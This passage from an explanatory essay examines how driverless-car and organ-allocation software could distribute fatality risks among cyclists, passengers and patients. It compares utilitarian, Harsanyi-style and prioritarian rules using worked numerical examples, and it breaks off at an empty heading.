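# How autonomous systems should weigh risks to the most vulnerable when someone may die

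## The decision and the meanings of "most vulnerable"

Autonomous systems are machines and programs that act without a person's approval at each step, and some of them affect who lives and who dies. Software in a driverless car sets how much room a cyclist gets. Software in a transplant network ranks the patients who could receive a donated lung. Such programs usually make one person's death somewhat more likely and another's somewhat less likely, rather than killing or saving anyone outright. Moral philosophers have long argued about how to distribute such risks, and one recurring proposal is to put the most vulnerable first. This is hard to apply because "vulnerable" has at least five meanings, which often apply to different people, and a commitment to impartiality does not settle whether to favour any of them.

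### From crash dilemmas to ordinary driving

Public debate about driverless cars usually starts from the trolley problem, a thought experiment that the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and the driver can save them only by steering onto a track where the trolley will kill one. In the driverless version, a car must either hit several pedestrians or swerve and kill its own passenger. Many engineers reply that no car will ever face such a choice. David Twohig, who has worked for the robotaxi company Waymo, calls the dilemma a myth in *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir*, an August 2026 article on the French motoring site Caradisiac. He argues that, in theory, a self-driving car never gets into a position where it cannot prevent the accident.

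The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich gives a more careful version of this argument. A real trolley dilemma needs a crash that nobody can avoid and a car that still has enough control to determine whom it hits, and these rarely occur together. A slow car has that control but can also stop, while a car going too fast to stop probably cannot steer with much precision. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, grants this for the sake of argument but denies that it makes the thought experiments useless. The ideal gas law describes real gases quite well even though no real gas is ideal. Simplified cases may likewise show which features of an act matter, such as whether it kills someone or lets someone die. This defends trolley cases as a tool for philosophers, but it leaves open whether a car in normal traffic makes any morally important decisions.

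It does, nearly all the time. *Autonomous Driving Ethics* (Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues, 2021) describes a car that drives between a cyclist and a truck. Its software picks one path from a continuous range. A path nearer the cyclist puts more of the risk on the cyclist, who would come off far worse in a collision with the car. A path nearer the truck puts more of the risk on the people in the car, because the truck is so much heavier. Himmelreich's argument does not apply here, because the car is under full control. Emergency braking does not avoid the choice either, since the car has to drive somewhere in its lane. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, a doctoral thesis (Krügel, 2024), mentions braking as another example, because a car that brakes harder is less likely to hit the vehicle in front but more likely to be hit from behind.

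On a single trip, the chance of a death is tiny. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that one lane position gives the cyclist a 3-in-100-million chance of dying and the passenger a 1-in-100-million chance, and that a position further over reverses the two. Over a billion such encounters, the first position would kill about thirty cyclists and ten passengers, and the second about ten cyclists and thirty passengers. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2022), which asked a sample of the German public about similar lane choices, notes that if a traffic situation occurs a million times, accidents are unavoidable in the aggregate. Whoever writes the lane-keeping code therefore determines in advance roughly how the deaths will be divided between cyclists and passengers.

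Software that only minimises collisions still raises ethical questions, because it distributes risk among road users. In the situations that Krügel and Uhl drew, a car has the lowest overall chance of a collision when it drives exactly midway between two neighbouring road users. If one is on a bicycle and the other is in a car, the cyclist is much more likely to die, even though both are equally likely to be hit. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan also point out, in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, that a car built only to avoid crashes has no way to choose once every available path is likely to cause casualties.

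Simulations offer some evidence on how much risk a planner can move. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) simulated 683 traffic scenarios at junctions, merges and on a highway. They defined risk as the expected severity of a collision and calculated it for both parties in each encounter, since a collision can hurt one much more than the other. An "egoistic" setting minimised the car's own risk, an "altruistic" setting minimised everyone else's, and a "collective" setting minimised the average of the two. At one T-junction, the egoistic car turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the collective car stopped and let it pass. Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective setting raised the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7 percent and cut the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 percent. The altruistic setting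 produced the highest total risk because it shifted so much onto the car. The study measured modelled risk, not deaths, and the simulated road users never reacted to the car, so the exact percentages may not carry over to a street, though it seems secure that a software setting changes who bears the danger.

Krügel describes a Google patent in which a car moves away from a truck on one side even though this brings it closer to a small car on the other. The same patent describes ways to give cyclists more room. A patent shows what a company has considered, which may differ from what its cars do. Geisslinger and colleagues recount that the European Union banned bull bars, the metal guards on the front of some vehicles, after studies found that they raised the risk to people outside the vehicle.

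In medicine, NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, introduced in 2018, scores adult patients across the country and directs each donated liver towards the patient most likely to benefit, while the others keep waiting, at whatever risk of death that brings. Triage software in emergency departments does something similar, since patients placed lower in the queue bear the added risk of a longer wait.

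### Fatality chances, and judging before or after the fact

Krügel notes that engineers tend to use "risk" for the probability of an unwanted event, such as a collision, while decision theorists usually mean the probability multiplied by the severity. Geisslinger and colleagues use the second meaning and write risk as R = p × H, where p is the probability of a collision, H is the harm it would do, and both depend on the path the car takes.

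For questions about death a narrower quantity will do. A person's *fatality chance* is the probability that this person dies if the system takes a given option. Suppose that a cyclist has a 1% chance of a collision and that such a collision kills a cyclist 40% of the time. The cyclist's fatality chance is 0.4%. A passenger in a car who has the same 1% chance of a collision, but whom it would kill only one time in a hundred, has a fatality chance of 0.01%. The *expected deaths* under an option are the sum of everyone's fatality chances:

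expected deaths = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

Here each p is one person's chance of dying. Ten people with a 1% chance each and one person with a 10% chance both give 0.1 expected deaths. Much of the disagreement between the theories is about whether those two cases are equally bad.

They also differ over when to judge. Suppose a hospital tosses a coin to decide which of two equally ill patients gets a lung. An *ex ante* judgement is based on each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, and here each patient has a 50% chance of living. An *ex post* judgement is based on the possible final outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In both outcomes one patient lives and the other dies, so neither is equal. Someone who cares about equality could therefore praise the coin toss when judging *ex ante* but find nothing in it to praise when judging *ex post*.

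Keeling sets out the standard model of choice under risk, which shows how an ex post judgement works in detail. List the possible worlds ω₁ to ωₙ, for instance one in which a pedestrian steps into the road and one in which she does not. An action leads to some outcome xᵢ in each world. Give each outcome a moral value u(xᵢ), multiply it by the system's degree of belief cr(ωᵢ) that this is the actual world, and add up:

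value of the action = Σ cr(ωᵢ) × u(xᵢ)

If u only subtracts one unit for each death, the action with the highest value also has the fewest expected deaths, so both approaches lead to the same choice. They can lead to different choices when the value of an outcome depends on the pattern of deaths, for instance if two deaths together are more than twice as bad as one.

### Five meanings of "vulnerable"

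A driverless car might be carrying an 80-year-old man, with a four-year-old girl in a child seat behind him, while a healthy 25-year-old woman cycles alongside. Which of them is the most vulnerable depends on what "vulnerable" means.

| Term | Meaning | Who it picks out |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile | more likely than others to die from the same impact or illness, for instance because of age | the man of 80 |
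| Exposed | lacking physical protection, as a pedestrian or cyclist does beside a car occupant | the cyclist |
| Worst-placed | having the highest fatality chance in the situation at hand | whoever is in most danger at that moment |
| Worse off | having lower well-being than others, usually measured over a whole life | depends on how their lives have gone |
| Dependent | relying on others for protection | the child |

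The cyclist is the most exposed of the three and probably the least fragile. Who is worst-placed can change with a small turn of the wheel. It is likely to be the cyclist if the car drives close to the cycle lane, and the old man if a truck is about to strike the car. Who is worse off depends on their biographies and on how short lives should be compared with long ones, and not directly on their bodies or the traffic. The old man may have had eighty good years, the cyclist may have spent most of her 25 years in poverty or pain, and the girl, if she dies at four, will have had very little life.

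A car can act on only some of these meanings. According to Geisslinger and colleagues, its software can use the type of road user (which roughly indicates mass and protection), the difference in speed, and the likely angle of impact. It has no data on how many people are in another vehicle, where they sit, or whether they have seat belts and airbags. The software can therefore register exposure fairly easily and roughly estimate who is worst placed, but it mostly cannot assess how fragile someone in another car is or how anyone's life has gone. A hospital differs because it has ages and diagnoses on file.

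The American scoring system for donor lungs shows how different meanings of "most vulnerable" can conflict within one formula. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) runs the system, and its *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) gives the current weights. Out of 100 points, a patient can receive up to 23.61 for being unlikely to survive a year on the waiting list, which favours the worst-placed. A patient can also receive up to 23.61 for good prospects of surviving five years after the transplant, which counts against the fragile. Candidates who were under 18 when they joined the list get a flat 18.89 points. One could defend that bonus by citing children's dependence or how little life they have had. A committee instructed to put the most vulnerable first would not know from that instruction which of these numbers to raise.

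### What impartiality leaves open

An *impartial rule* is one whose verdict stays the same when the people affected swap places. A person's "place" is their chance of dying under each option, plus their well-being if the rule depends on it. It does not include their name or whether they bought the car.

A rule of always protecting the car's own passenger fails this test. According to Geisslinger and colleagues, Mercedes-Benz announced in 2016 that its self-driving cars would put the people inside ahead of pedestrians. Suppose that option X gives the passenger a 10% chance of dying and a cyclist none, while option Y gives each of them a 6% chance. The rule selects Y. If the two swap positions, so that X gives the cyclist the 10% chance and the passenger none, the rule selects X. The choice changes even though the risks are the same size and only the people bearing them have switched.

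Many other rules pass, but they don't all select the same option. The fatality chances add up to 0.10 for X and 0.12 for Y, so a rule that minimises the sum selects X. The highest fatality chance is 10% for X and 6% for Y, so a rule that minimises the highest chance selects Y. Between these two are rules that add the chances but give extra weight to high ones. Squaring each chance before adding gives 0.01 for X and 0.0072 for Y, which favours Y. A milder weighting (raising each chance to the power 1.1 instead of 2) favours X. The swap changes none of these results, because a sum or a maximum is the same whichever person has which number.

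Extra weight for high risks is used in practice as well as in philosophy. In OPTN's lung formula, a patient expected to live through the whole year on the waiting list gets no points for urgency, and one with no expected survival gets the full 23.61. A patient with half a year of expected survival gets about 4 points, a sixth of the maximum rather than half. The formula as a whole may be right or wrong, but this curve doesn't favour any named individual. Impartiality rules out that kind of favouritism, but it doesn't settle whether a large danger to one person is worse than the same total danger spread over several people.

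### The running example

An invented case makes the theories easier to compare. A driverless car with one passenger is travelling between a cyclist and a truck, and it can no longer keep everyone safe. Option A keeps the car close to the cyclist, option B moves it towards the truck, and option C moves it closer still to the truck. The cyclist and the passenger are alike in age, health and fortune unless stated otherwise, and the truck driver is in no danger.

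| Option | Cyclist's fatality chance | Passenger's fatality chance | Expected deaths | Chance that nobody dies | Chance that both die |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 2% | 0.32 | 68.6% | 0.6% |
| B | 20% | 14% | 0.34 | 68.8% | 2.8% |
| C | 18% | 18% | 0.36 | 67.2% | 3.2% |

The last two columns assume that the risks are independent, meaning that one person's death makes the other's neither more nor less likely. Under A, the chance that nobody dies is 0.70 × 0.98, or 0.686. This simplification matters to anyone who judges ex post. If the car could kill only one of the two, the expected deaths would be the same, but the chance that nobody dies would be 68%, 66% and 64%, and B would lose its slight lead in that column.

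The fatality chances are far higher than in ordinary driving, which makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Dividing them all by 10,000 would not change how A, B and C rank by expected deaths. Moving from A to B lowers the cyclist's fatality chance by 10 percentage points and raises the passenger's by 12. Moving from B to C lowers the cyclist's by another 2 points and raises the passenger's by another 4.

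## Minimising expected deaths: the utilitarian view

A utilitarian who treats every death as equally bad picks option A in the running example, because it has the fewest expected deaths. Over 10,000 such encounters, about 3,200 people would die under A, 3,400 under B and 3,600 under C. A looks harsh on the cyclist, who has a 30% chance of dying against the passenger's 2%, but anyone who prefers B has to explain why 200 more people should die so that cyclists and passengers share the danger more evenly.

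Utilitarianism, as Adler (2025) describes it in *Risk, Death, and Well-Being*, ranks possible worlds by the simple sum of the well-being in them. When outcomes are uncertain, its standard form ranks choices by the expected sum. If every death destroys the same amount of well-being and nothing else is at stake, the best choice is the one with the fewest expected deaths. A percentage point of added risk then counts the same whoever bears it, whether it raises that person's risk from 0% to 1% or from 29% to 30%.

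Impartiality alone does not require this, because squaring the chances before adding them is also impartial and would rule out A. The utilitarian needs a further argument for simply adding the chances, and the best known comes from the economist John Harsanyi.

### Harsanyi's equal-chance argument

Harsanyi first published the argument in 1953 and restated it in a chapter of *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982). He begins with what makes a judgement a moral one. A millionaire who prefers capitalism because it made him rich has expressed a personal preference. If he chose between capitalism and socialism on the assumption that he was equally likely to occupy any position in either, his preference would be a moral judgement. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, separate out the premises, which come to roughly this:

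1. One option is morally at least as good as another if a rational and sympathetic chooser, with an equal chance of being each person affected, would like it at least as much.
2. The chooser is sympathetic, which means judging each person's place as that person would, with their tastes and circumstances.
3. The chooser is rational, which means preferring the option with the highest expected utility (the probability-weighted value from the standard model of choice under risk).

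With n people, the chance of being any one of them is 1/n. If U₁ is the first person's expected utility under an option, U₂ the second's and so on, the chooser values the option at

(U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ) / n

This is the average expectation. If n stays the same, the option with the highest average also has the highest sum, so the chooser ranks options as a utilitarian would.

In the running example, n is 2. Survival counts as 1 and death as 0. The chooser is equally likely to be the cyclist or the passenger, so their chance of dying under A is ½ × 30% + ½ × 2% = 16%. It is 17% under B and 18% under C, so the chooser would pick A.

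Each premise has its critics. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, says that the equal chances can be read simply as the moral principle that everybody's interests start with the same weight. John Rawls has the chooser guard against ending up in the worst place. Harsanyi replies that if the choice gave the worst-off person undue priority, everyone else could complain afterwards. Under C, the passenger could object that their own risk rose by 16 points to lower the cyclist's by 12. The cyclist can also complain about A, so this does not settle the matter, but it does show that giving priority to the worst-placed person makes a particular other person worse off.

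The rationality premise is harder to defend than it looks. Whether the hospital tosses a coin for the lung or gives it to the first patient, the equal-chance chooser has a 50% chance of living, so the toss has no value to that chooser. People who think the toss is fairer usually reject an axiom behind the third premise, Independence, which says that mixing the same third prospect into two others never changes which of them is better. Harsanyi replied that the lottery of birth has already given everyone an equal chance of being anyone, but this is unlikely to satisfy a patient who wants a chance at this lung.

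His second proof does not need the imagined chooser. It assumes that expected utility governs both what is good for each person and what is good overall, and it adds a principle called *ex-ante Pareto*. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. Suppose that under one option a coin decides whether two people both live or both die, while under another it decides which of the two lives. Each person has a 50% chance of living either way, so by this principle the options are equally good. It follows that both people dying is exactly as bad as the two deaths would be separately, added together. A utilitarian who accepts this has no reason to choose B for its slightly better chance that nobody dies.

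### When the rule protects fragile and exposed people

The rule gives cyclists no special weight, but in ordinary traffic it usually protects them more than people in cars. Suppose a driverless car passes between a cyclist and an empty parked van. A collision would kill the cyclist 40% of the time, and hitting the van would kill the car's passenger 1% of the time. The collision chances in this table are invented.

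| Car's position | Chance of hitting cyclist | Chance of hitting van | Cyclist's fatality chance | Passenger's fatality chance | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearer the cyclist | 1% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.005% | 0.00405 |
| Nearer the van | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0.2% | 0.015% | 0.00215 |

Moving towards the van makes a collision of some kind more likely and still cuts expected deaths by almost half, because a collision is so much deadlier for the cyclist. (The same arithmetic would steer a car towards a cyclist who wears a helmet and away from one who does not, which looks like a penalty for being careful.)

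Minimising deaths also favours fragile people wherever help does more for them. If a vaccine halves anyone's chance of dying from an infection, a thousand doses prevent about fifty deaths among people with a 10% chance and about five among people with a 1% chance. Triage software that minimised deaths would send the doses to the more fragile group. It would give fragile patients lower priority where treatment does little for them, as the five-year survival points in the American lung formula do.

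The rule depends only on how much an option changes each person's chance of dying, not on how high that chance was to begin with. In the running example it favours A, because steering towards the truck (B) adds more to the passenger's risk than it takes off the cyclist's. If B gave the passenger an 11% chance of dying instead of 14%, expected deaths under B would be 0.31 and the rule would favour B. So a utilitarian can have a policy of giving cyclists more room and still, in a case like this one, choose A and leave the cyclist with fifteen times the passenger's risk.

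### Deaths, life-years and lost well-being

So far every death has counted the same. A utilitarian could instead minimise the years of life or the well-being lost, and these two aims can favour different choices. Suppose a system must expose either Ana to a 10% chance of death or Ben to a 15% chance. Ana would otherwise live another 40 years and Ben another 20, but Ana is in chronic pain, and a year of her life contains half as much well-being as a year of his. The expected loss is 4 years for Ana and 3 for Ben, so minimising lost years means putting the risk on Ben. Minimising lost well-being means putting it on Ana, because 4 years of her life contain only as much well-being as 2 of his.

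| What the system minimises | Expected loss if Ana bears the risk | Expected loss if Ben bears it | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 0.10 | 0.15 | Ana |
| Life-years | 4 | 3 | Ben |
| Well-being, in years like Ben's | 2 | 3 | Ana |

Harsanyi's argument supports the last of these, since the chooser averages utilities, which measure how good each person's situation is for them. Two of his examples support it too. In the first, two patients have pneumonia and there is enough antibiotic for only one of them. One patient is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. One of them will die whichever way the doctor decides, so counting deaths gives no reason to prefer either, but Harsanyi gives the drug to the otherwise healthy patient because it would do much more good. In the second, a society can spend its spare resources on advanced mathematics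 for someone with an exceptional gift, or on training that would slightly help someone with a severe mental disability. Harsanyi chooses the mathematics, and since neither option lengthens anyone's life, his choice cannot be based on years of life either.

Many readers will find the second verdict much less comfortable than the first. A system that minimised lost well-being would give less protection to anyone whose future it rated as shorter or worse, which raises separate questions about age and disability. It would also have to compare well-being between people. In his chapter in the Sen and Williams volume, Harsanyi says that people do this every day through imaginative empathy, for instance when a family decides who most needs the last nut on a trip. He warns that someone who dislikes fish can easily misjudge how much a devoted fish eater enjoys it. Car software cannot make such comparisons,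 because it has almost no information about the people around it. Counting deaths is therefore a defensible substitute for counting well-being in a car, but a hospital with full records would need some other reason to count only deaths.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk also point out that the theorems yield a sum of utilities, and that utility might rise more slowly than well-being. If utility is the square root of well-being, two people with 5 units each score about 4.5 in total, while one with 10 and one with none score about 3.2, though the well-being adds up to 10 in both cases. A chooser with that utility scale avoids gambling with well-being, and the resulting rule gives extra weight to the worse off, which is prioritarianism. To get utilitarianism, Harsanyi needs the further claim that a fifty-fifty gamble between doubling one's well-being and losing it all is exactly as good as keeping what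 one has, though few people would take that gamble. The shape of the utility scale makes no difference to the running example, because the two people are alike and each either lives or dies, so each death removes the same amount of utility.

### The separateness of persons

In the introduction to their volume, Amartya Sen and Bernard Williams object that utilitarianism takes a very narrow view of what a person is. They argue that adding up utilities loses track of who has them, so that individual people matter no more to the result than individual petrol tanks matter to a study of a country's petrol use. This is a problem when one person bears a risk for another's benefit. A patient may sensibly accept a 2% chance of dying in an operation that removes a 30% chance of dying from a tumour, since the same person runs the risk and gets the benefit, but under option A the cyclist runs the risk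 and the passenger gets the benefit. Harsanyi's chooser treats the second case like the first by imagining that one person might be either the cyclist or the passenger, but no actual person is both.

One reply is that the theory is more individualist than this objection suggests. The ex-ante Pareto principle makes the overall judgement depend only on what is good for each person, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that Harsanyi meant it to exclude the separate interests of a state or a culture. Harsanyi also answers a related charge, which he finds in Rawls, that favouring whoever would benefit most treats the other person as a mere means. He says that using someone as a means involves using their body or abilities for others without proper concern for their own interests, and that denying a patient a drug they had no prior right to does not do this. He adds that if it did, giving absolute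 priority to one person's small need over another's large one would be worse.

These replies show that utilitarians do attend to individuals, but they do not explain how a gain to the passenger makes up for a loss to the cyclist. Still, the objection may not support choosing B. Moving from A to B takes 12 points of safety from the passenger to give the cyclist 10, which also imposes a loss on one person for the sake of another. A defender of B must explain why the cyclist's 10 points matter more than the passenger's 12, and the fact that they are different people does not explain it. The objection is stronger when many small benefits are added together to outweigh one person's large loss.

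### Risk that piles up on one person

Suppose one option gives each of a hundred people a 1.01% chance of dying and another kills one person for certain. The first has 1.01 expected deaths and the second has 1, so a system that minimises expected deaths would choose the second, even if all hundred people would gladly take their small risks to spare that person.

Utilitarians can reply that a policy applies to many encounters, and that people change places between them. Someone who is the cyclist in half of all cases like the running example, and the passenger in the other half, has an average risk of 16% per encounter under A and 17% under B, so A is safer for that person too. More generally, if q is the share of encounters in which someone is the cyclist, A is safer than B for them when

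30q + 2(1 − q) < 20q + 14(1 − q)

which holds when q is below 6/11, or about 55%. Anyone who cycles less than that does better under A, and has reason to want it on grounds of self-interest alone. But those who cycle more do worse. A person who is the cyclist nine times in ten has an average risk of 27.2% under A and 19.4% under B. Some people cycle because they are too young to drive or cannot afford a car, and they cannot even out their risk by changing places. The reply is good for people who mix their travel and poor for people who do not. What the utilitarian can still say to the habitual cyclist is that B kills more people, which is true, and that the cyclist would have chosen A from behind an equal chance of being anyone, which is the point in dispute.

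### Hübner and White's case against pure harm minimisation

Hübner and White (2018), in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, argue against the proposal that the law should require every driverless car to minimise harm. Its supporters argue that if owners could choose their own settings, each would choose to protect themselves, and everyone would be less safe than under a common rule. They add that since nobody knows what position they will be in during a future crash, a self-interested person should want the rule that harms the fewest people. Hübner and White note that this resembles Harsanyi's argument, but applies to the distribution of injuries and deaths rather than resources.

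They think the difference matters because the same reasoning supports the "survival lottery", a thought experiment that the philosopher John Harris published in 1975. Whenever two or more patients are dying because they need different organs, a computer picks a healthy person at random, and doctors kill that person and transplant the organs. With one healthy person and two patients, someone with an equal chance of being any of the three has a one-in-three chance of surviving without the lottery and a two-in-three chance with it, but almost everyone still rejects the lottery.

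Hübner and White argue that harm minimisation ignores whether a person was already involved in the danger. They offer two ways to decide who is involved and do not choose between them. The first comes from the philosopher Philippa Foot, who held that a doctor may refuse one patient a huge dose of a drug to save five others with it, but may not kill a patient for his organs. Only rights to help conflict in the drug case, whereas the killing violates a right not to be harmed. On this view, people are uninvolved if they would be safe were the car to take no action. The second comes from Judith Jarvis Thomson and depends on the claims people have in a particular situation. Railway workmen who know the danger and get extra pay for it have a weaker claim not to be hit by a runaway trolley than a picnicker whom the mayor has assured that the track is safe. On this view, someone in a roadside café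 is uninvolved because she can reasonably expect to be safe there and never agreed to the hazards of traffic.

Hübner and White would not let a car swerve into a café to reduce the number of deaths, because they apply harm minimisation only to choices among people who are already involved. This limits the utilitarian rule rather than replacing it. They also say that other drivers could predict a car with fixed limits more easily than one that recalculates every option.

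A utilitarian can accept the limit for a different reason. People would be afraid to walk on pavements if cars might mount them to save others, just as they would be afraid of hospitals under Harris's lottery, and that fear reduces well-being. This reasoning is a form of *indirect* utilitarianism, which uses total well-being to choose general rules rather than individual acts. It probably leads to the same rule about cafés. But on this view the objection to killing the healthy person depends on other people finding out, whereas most people think the killing is wrong because of what the doctors do to the victim.

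The criticism mostly doesn't apply to the running example, since the cyclist and the passenger are both on the road and every option puts both at some risk. The first way of drawing the line is also hard to apply to a car, because a car is always steering and has no obvious equivalent of taking no action. On the second, both people have entered traffic, so A stands. But Hübner and White also count it in a bystander's favour that she gets no benefit from driverless cars, and neither the cyclist nor the woman in the café gets any.

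## Extra weight for the worse off: the prioritarian view

Prioritarianism holds that a benefit of a given size matters more the worse off its recipient is, so it may give a reason to prefer option B even though the passenger loses more safety than the cyclist gains. Whether it does depends on what makes someone worse off when nobody yet knows who will die. Prioritarians disagree about this, and the version of the view with the better arguments favors option A.

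### Parfit's view and its formula

The philosopher Derek Parfit brought the view to wide attention in a 1991 lecture. He started from Thomas Nagel's case of a parent deciding where to live with two children. The healthy child would be better off in a suburb, while the other has a serious health condition and could get treatment in a city. *Equality and Priority* (Parfit, 1997) puts figures on the choice, though Parfit warns that nobody could measure lives so precisely.

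| Move to | Healthy child | Ill child |
|---|---|---|
| City | 20 | 10 |
| Suburb | 25 | 9 |

The suburb has the higher total, 34 against 30, so a utilitarian would move there. A prioritarian may choose the city, because the ill child is much worse off and a gain of 1 for that child could count for more than a gain of 5 for the healthy child.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) gives the standard formula. Take each person's lifetime well-being w, pass it through a function g, and add up the results:

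value of an outcome = g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ)

The function has to be increasing, so that extra well-being always counts for something, and strictly concave, so that each further unit adds less than the one before. With the square root, for example, raising someone from 4 to 9 adds 1 to the total, while raising someone from 49 to 54, also a gain of 5, adds only about 0.35.

The curve determines how much priority the worse off get. In Nagel's case, the suburb still ranks higher with square roots, by 8 to 7.63, and also with logarithms. With a curve that bends more sharply, such as g(w) = −1/w, the city ranks slightly higher (−0.150 against −0.151). Prioritarianism is therefore a family of rules, and someone who accepts the general idea still has to choose a curve before using it to decide a real case.

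Adler offers one argument for using a curve at all, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry sets out. Suppose that a system can move a fixed amount of well-being from Iris, who has more, to Juan, who has less, without making Juan better off than Iris. Each has a claim to the outcome that is better for them, and the amounts at stake are equal. If a person's level of well-being affects the strength of their claim at all, it must make Juan's stronger. A utilitarian can reply that only the size of the benefit matters, but the argument does show that a prioritarian needs to assume little.

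### How priority differs from equality

Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must accept that removing it is always good in one respect. Suppose a fault in a car raised the passenger's risk of death to match the cyclist's, without making the cyclist any safer. The risks would be more equal, so on this view the change would be an improvement in one respect. Parfit named this the levelling-down objection. A prioritarian would see no improvement, because nobody would be better off.

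Parfit compared the badly off to people at high altitude, who find it hard to breathe whether or not anyone else is lower down. A low level of well-being likewise makes a benefit matter more, even if everyone else is just as low. This leads to a practical difference, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry illustrates with three people. A rule that values equality might count the lowest level of well-being three times, the middle level twice and the highest level once. Changing Able from 50 to 54 and Baker from 100 to 90 then has this effect:

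| Rick's level | Score before the change | Score after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 390 | 392 |
| 10 | 230 | 228 |

The change does not affect Rick, yet it is an improvement if he is at 70 and a loss if he is at 10. A prioritarian adds up each person's contribution separately, so Rick contributes the same amount before and after and makes no difference to the comparison. In the running example, the truck driver is in no danger under any option, so prioritarian software could ignore how the driver's life has gone. Software with the three-two-one rule would need that information.

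The two views can still agree about every choice. The entry reports a theorem that any prioritarian ranking of outcomes is identical to a ranking by total well-being minus some measure of inequality. An egalitarian who adopted that measure would make the same choices as the prioritarian, but for a different reason.

### Where to apply the curve when the outcome is uncertain

Under risk, each person has several possible levels of well-being. Ex post prioritarianism applies the curve to each possible level and then takes the expectation. Ex ante prioritarianism takes each person's expected well-being and then applies the curve to that. Gustafsson (2021), in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, writes both out in full, and in words they are:

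ex post value = sum over everyone of the expected value of g(w)

ex ante value = sum over everyone of g(the expected value of w)

The order makes a large difference when someone may die. In the running example, let death count as 0 and survival as 1. Someone with fatality chance p contributes this much to the ex post total:

(1 − p) × g(1) + p × g(0) = g(1) − p × [g(1) − g(0)]

The term in square brackets is the same for everyone, so each percentage point of risk counts equally, as it does for a utilitarian. Option A therefore has the highest ex post value, because it has the fewest expected deaths. This holds however sharply the curve bends, as long as it has a value at 0.

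On the ex ante version, the cyclist is worse off under A because her prospects are worse. Her expected well-being is her chance of surviving, 0.70, and the passenger's is 0.98. With a logarithmic curve, the value of A is ln 0.70 + ln 0.98. A sum of logarithms equals the logarithm of the product, so the options rank by the product of the two people's survival chances.

| Option | Survival chances (cyclist, passenger) | Sum (the ex post ranking) | Sum of square roots | Product (the logarithmic ranking) |
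|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70, 0.98 | 1.68 | 1.827 | 0.686 |
| B | 0.80, 0.86 | 1.66 | 1.822 | 0.688 |
| C | 0.82, 0.82 | 1.64 | 1.811 | 0.672 |

B ranks narrowly first under the logarithm, but A ranks first under the square root, even though the square root also gives extra weight to poor prospects. Economists often use a family of curves with a single priority parameter γ, where 0 means no priority, ½ gives the square root and 1 gives the logarithm. The ex ante choice changes from A to B when γ reaches about 0.9, and from B to C only at about 20. As γ grows without limit, the rule approaches maximin, which depends only on the worst-placed person.

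### What the logarithmic rule implies about deaths

Bovens and Fleurbaey (2012), in *Evaluating Life or Death Prospects*, classify the possible rules for cases where each person either lives or dies. They start with two people whose risks are independent and compare ways of judging the individual chances with ways of judging the final outcomes. When the risks are independent, the logarithmic rule ranks options by the product of the survival chances, which is the chance that both people survive.

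A little algebra shows how unusual this makes it as a view about outcomes. Let one death count as 1 unit of badness and two deaths as D units. If the fatality chances are p and q, exactly one person dies with probability p + q − 2pq, and both die with probability pq. The expected badness is

p + q + (D − 2) × pq

If D is 2, the last term disappears and the rule minimises expected deaths. If D is 1, the expression becomes the chance that somebody dies, and minimising that maximises the chance that everyone survives. The logarithmic rule therefore makes the same choices as someone who thinks two deaths are no worse than one. In the running example, B beats A only if D is below about 1.09, which means the second death counts for less than a tenth as much as the first.

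When two people's risks are independent, evening them out without changing their sum raises both the chance that nobody dies and the chance that both die. If one person has a 20% chance of dying and the other has none, there is an 80% chance that nobody dies and no chance that both do. If each has a 10% chance, those chances rise to 81% and 1%. Someone who considers two deaths more than twice as bad as one (D above 2) would have a reason to leave the risks unequal.

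An ex ante prioritarian can reply that she is concerned with the cyclist's poor prospects, not the number of deaths. The match between the logarithmic rule's choice and the best chance that nobody dies depends on the two risks being independent. If the car could kill only one of the two people, A would give the best chance that nobody dies, but the rule would still choose B because it uses only each person's individual chances. So her position is consistent, but she can't defend it by appealing to a better chance that everyone survives.

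The rule has a stranger consequence when someone faces certain death. Suppose that one option kills Ann for certain and leaves Ben safe, while another gives each of them an independent 99% chance of dying. The product of their survival chances is 0 under the first option and 0.0001 under the second, so the rule favors the second, even though it raises the expected number of deaths from 1 to 1.98.

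The rule also stops selecting B when the risks are lower. If every fatality chance in the running example were a tenth lower, the products would be 0.7169 for A and 0.7167 for B, so the rule would select A. In ordinary driving, nearly everyone's survival chance is close to 1, where the logarithmic curve is almost straight, so the rule hardly differs from minimising expected deaths. A prioritarian who wants to give cyclists extra room in normal traffic will therefore need a different curve.

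One possible rule is to square each person's chance of dying and choose the option with the lowest sum. This rule is also ex ante prioritarian, and it picks B in the running example whether the risks are large or small. But it gives small risks almost no weight, which is a serious drawback for software that runs in millions of cars. One person with a 1% chance of dying scores 0.0001, and so do ten thousand people with a 0.01% chance each, although the large group has a hundred times as many expected deaths.

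### Choosing for one person

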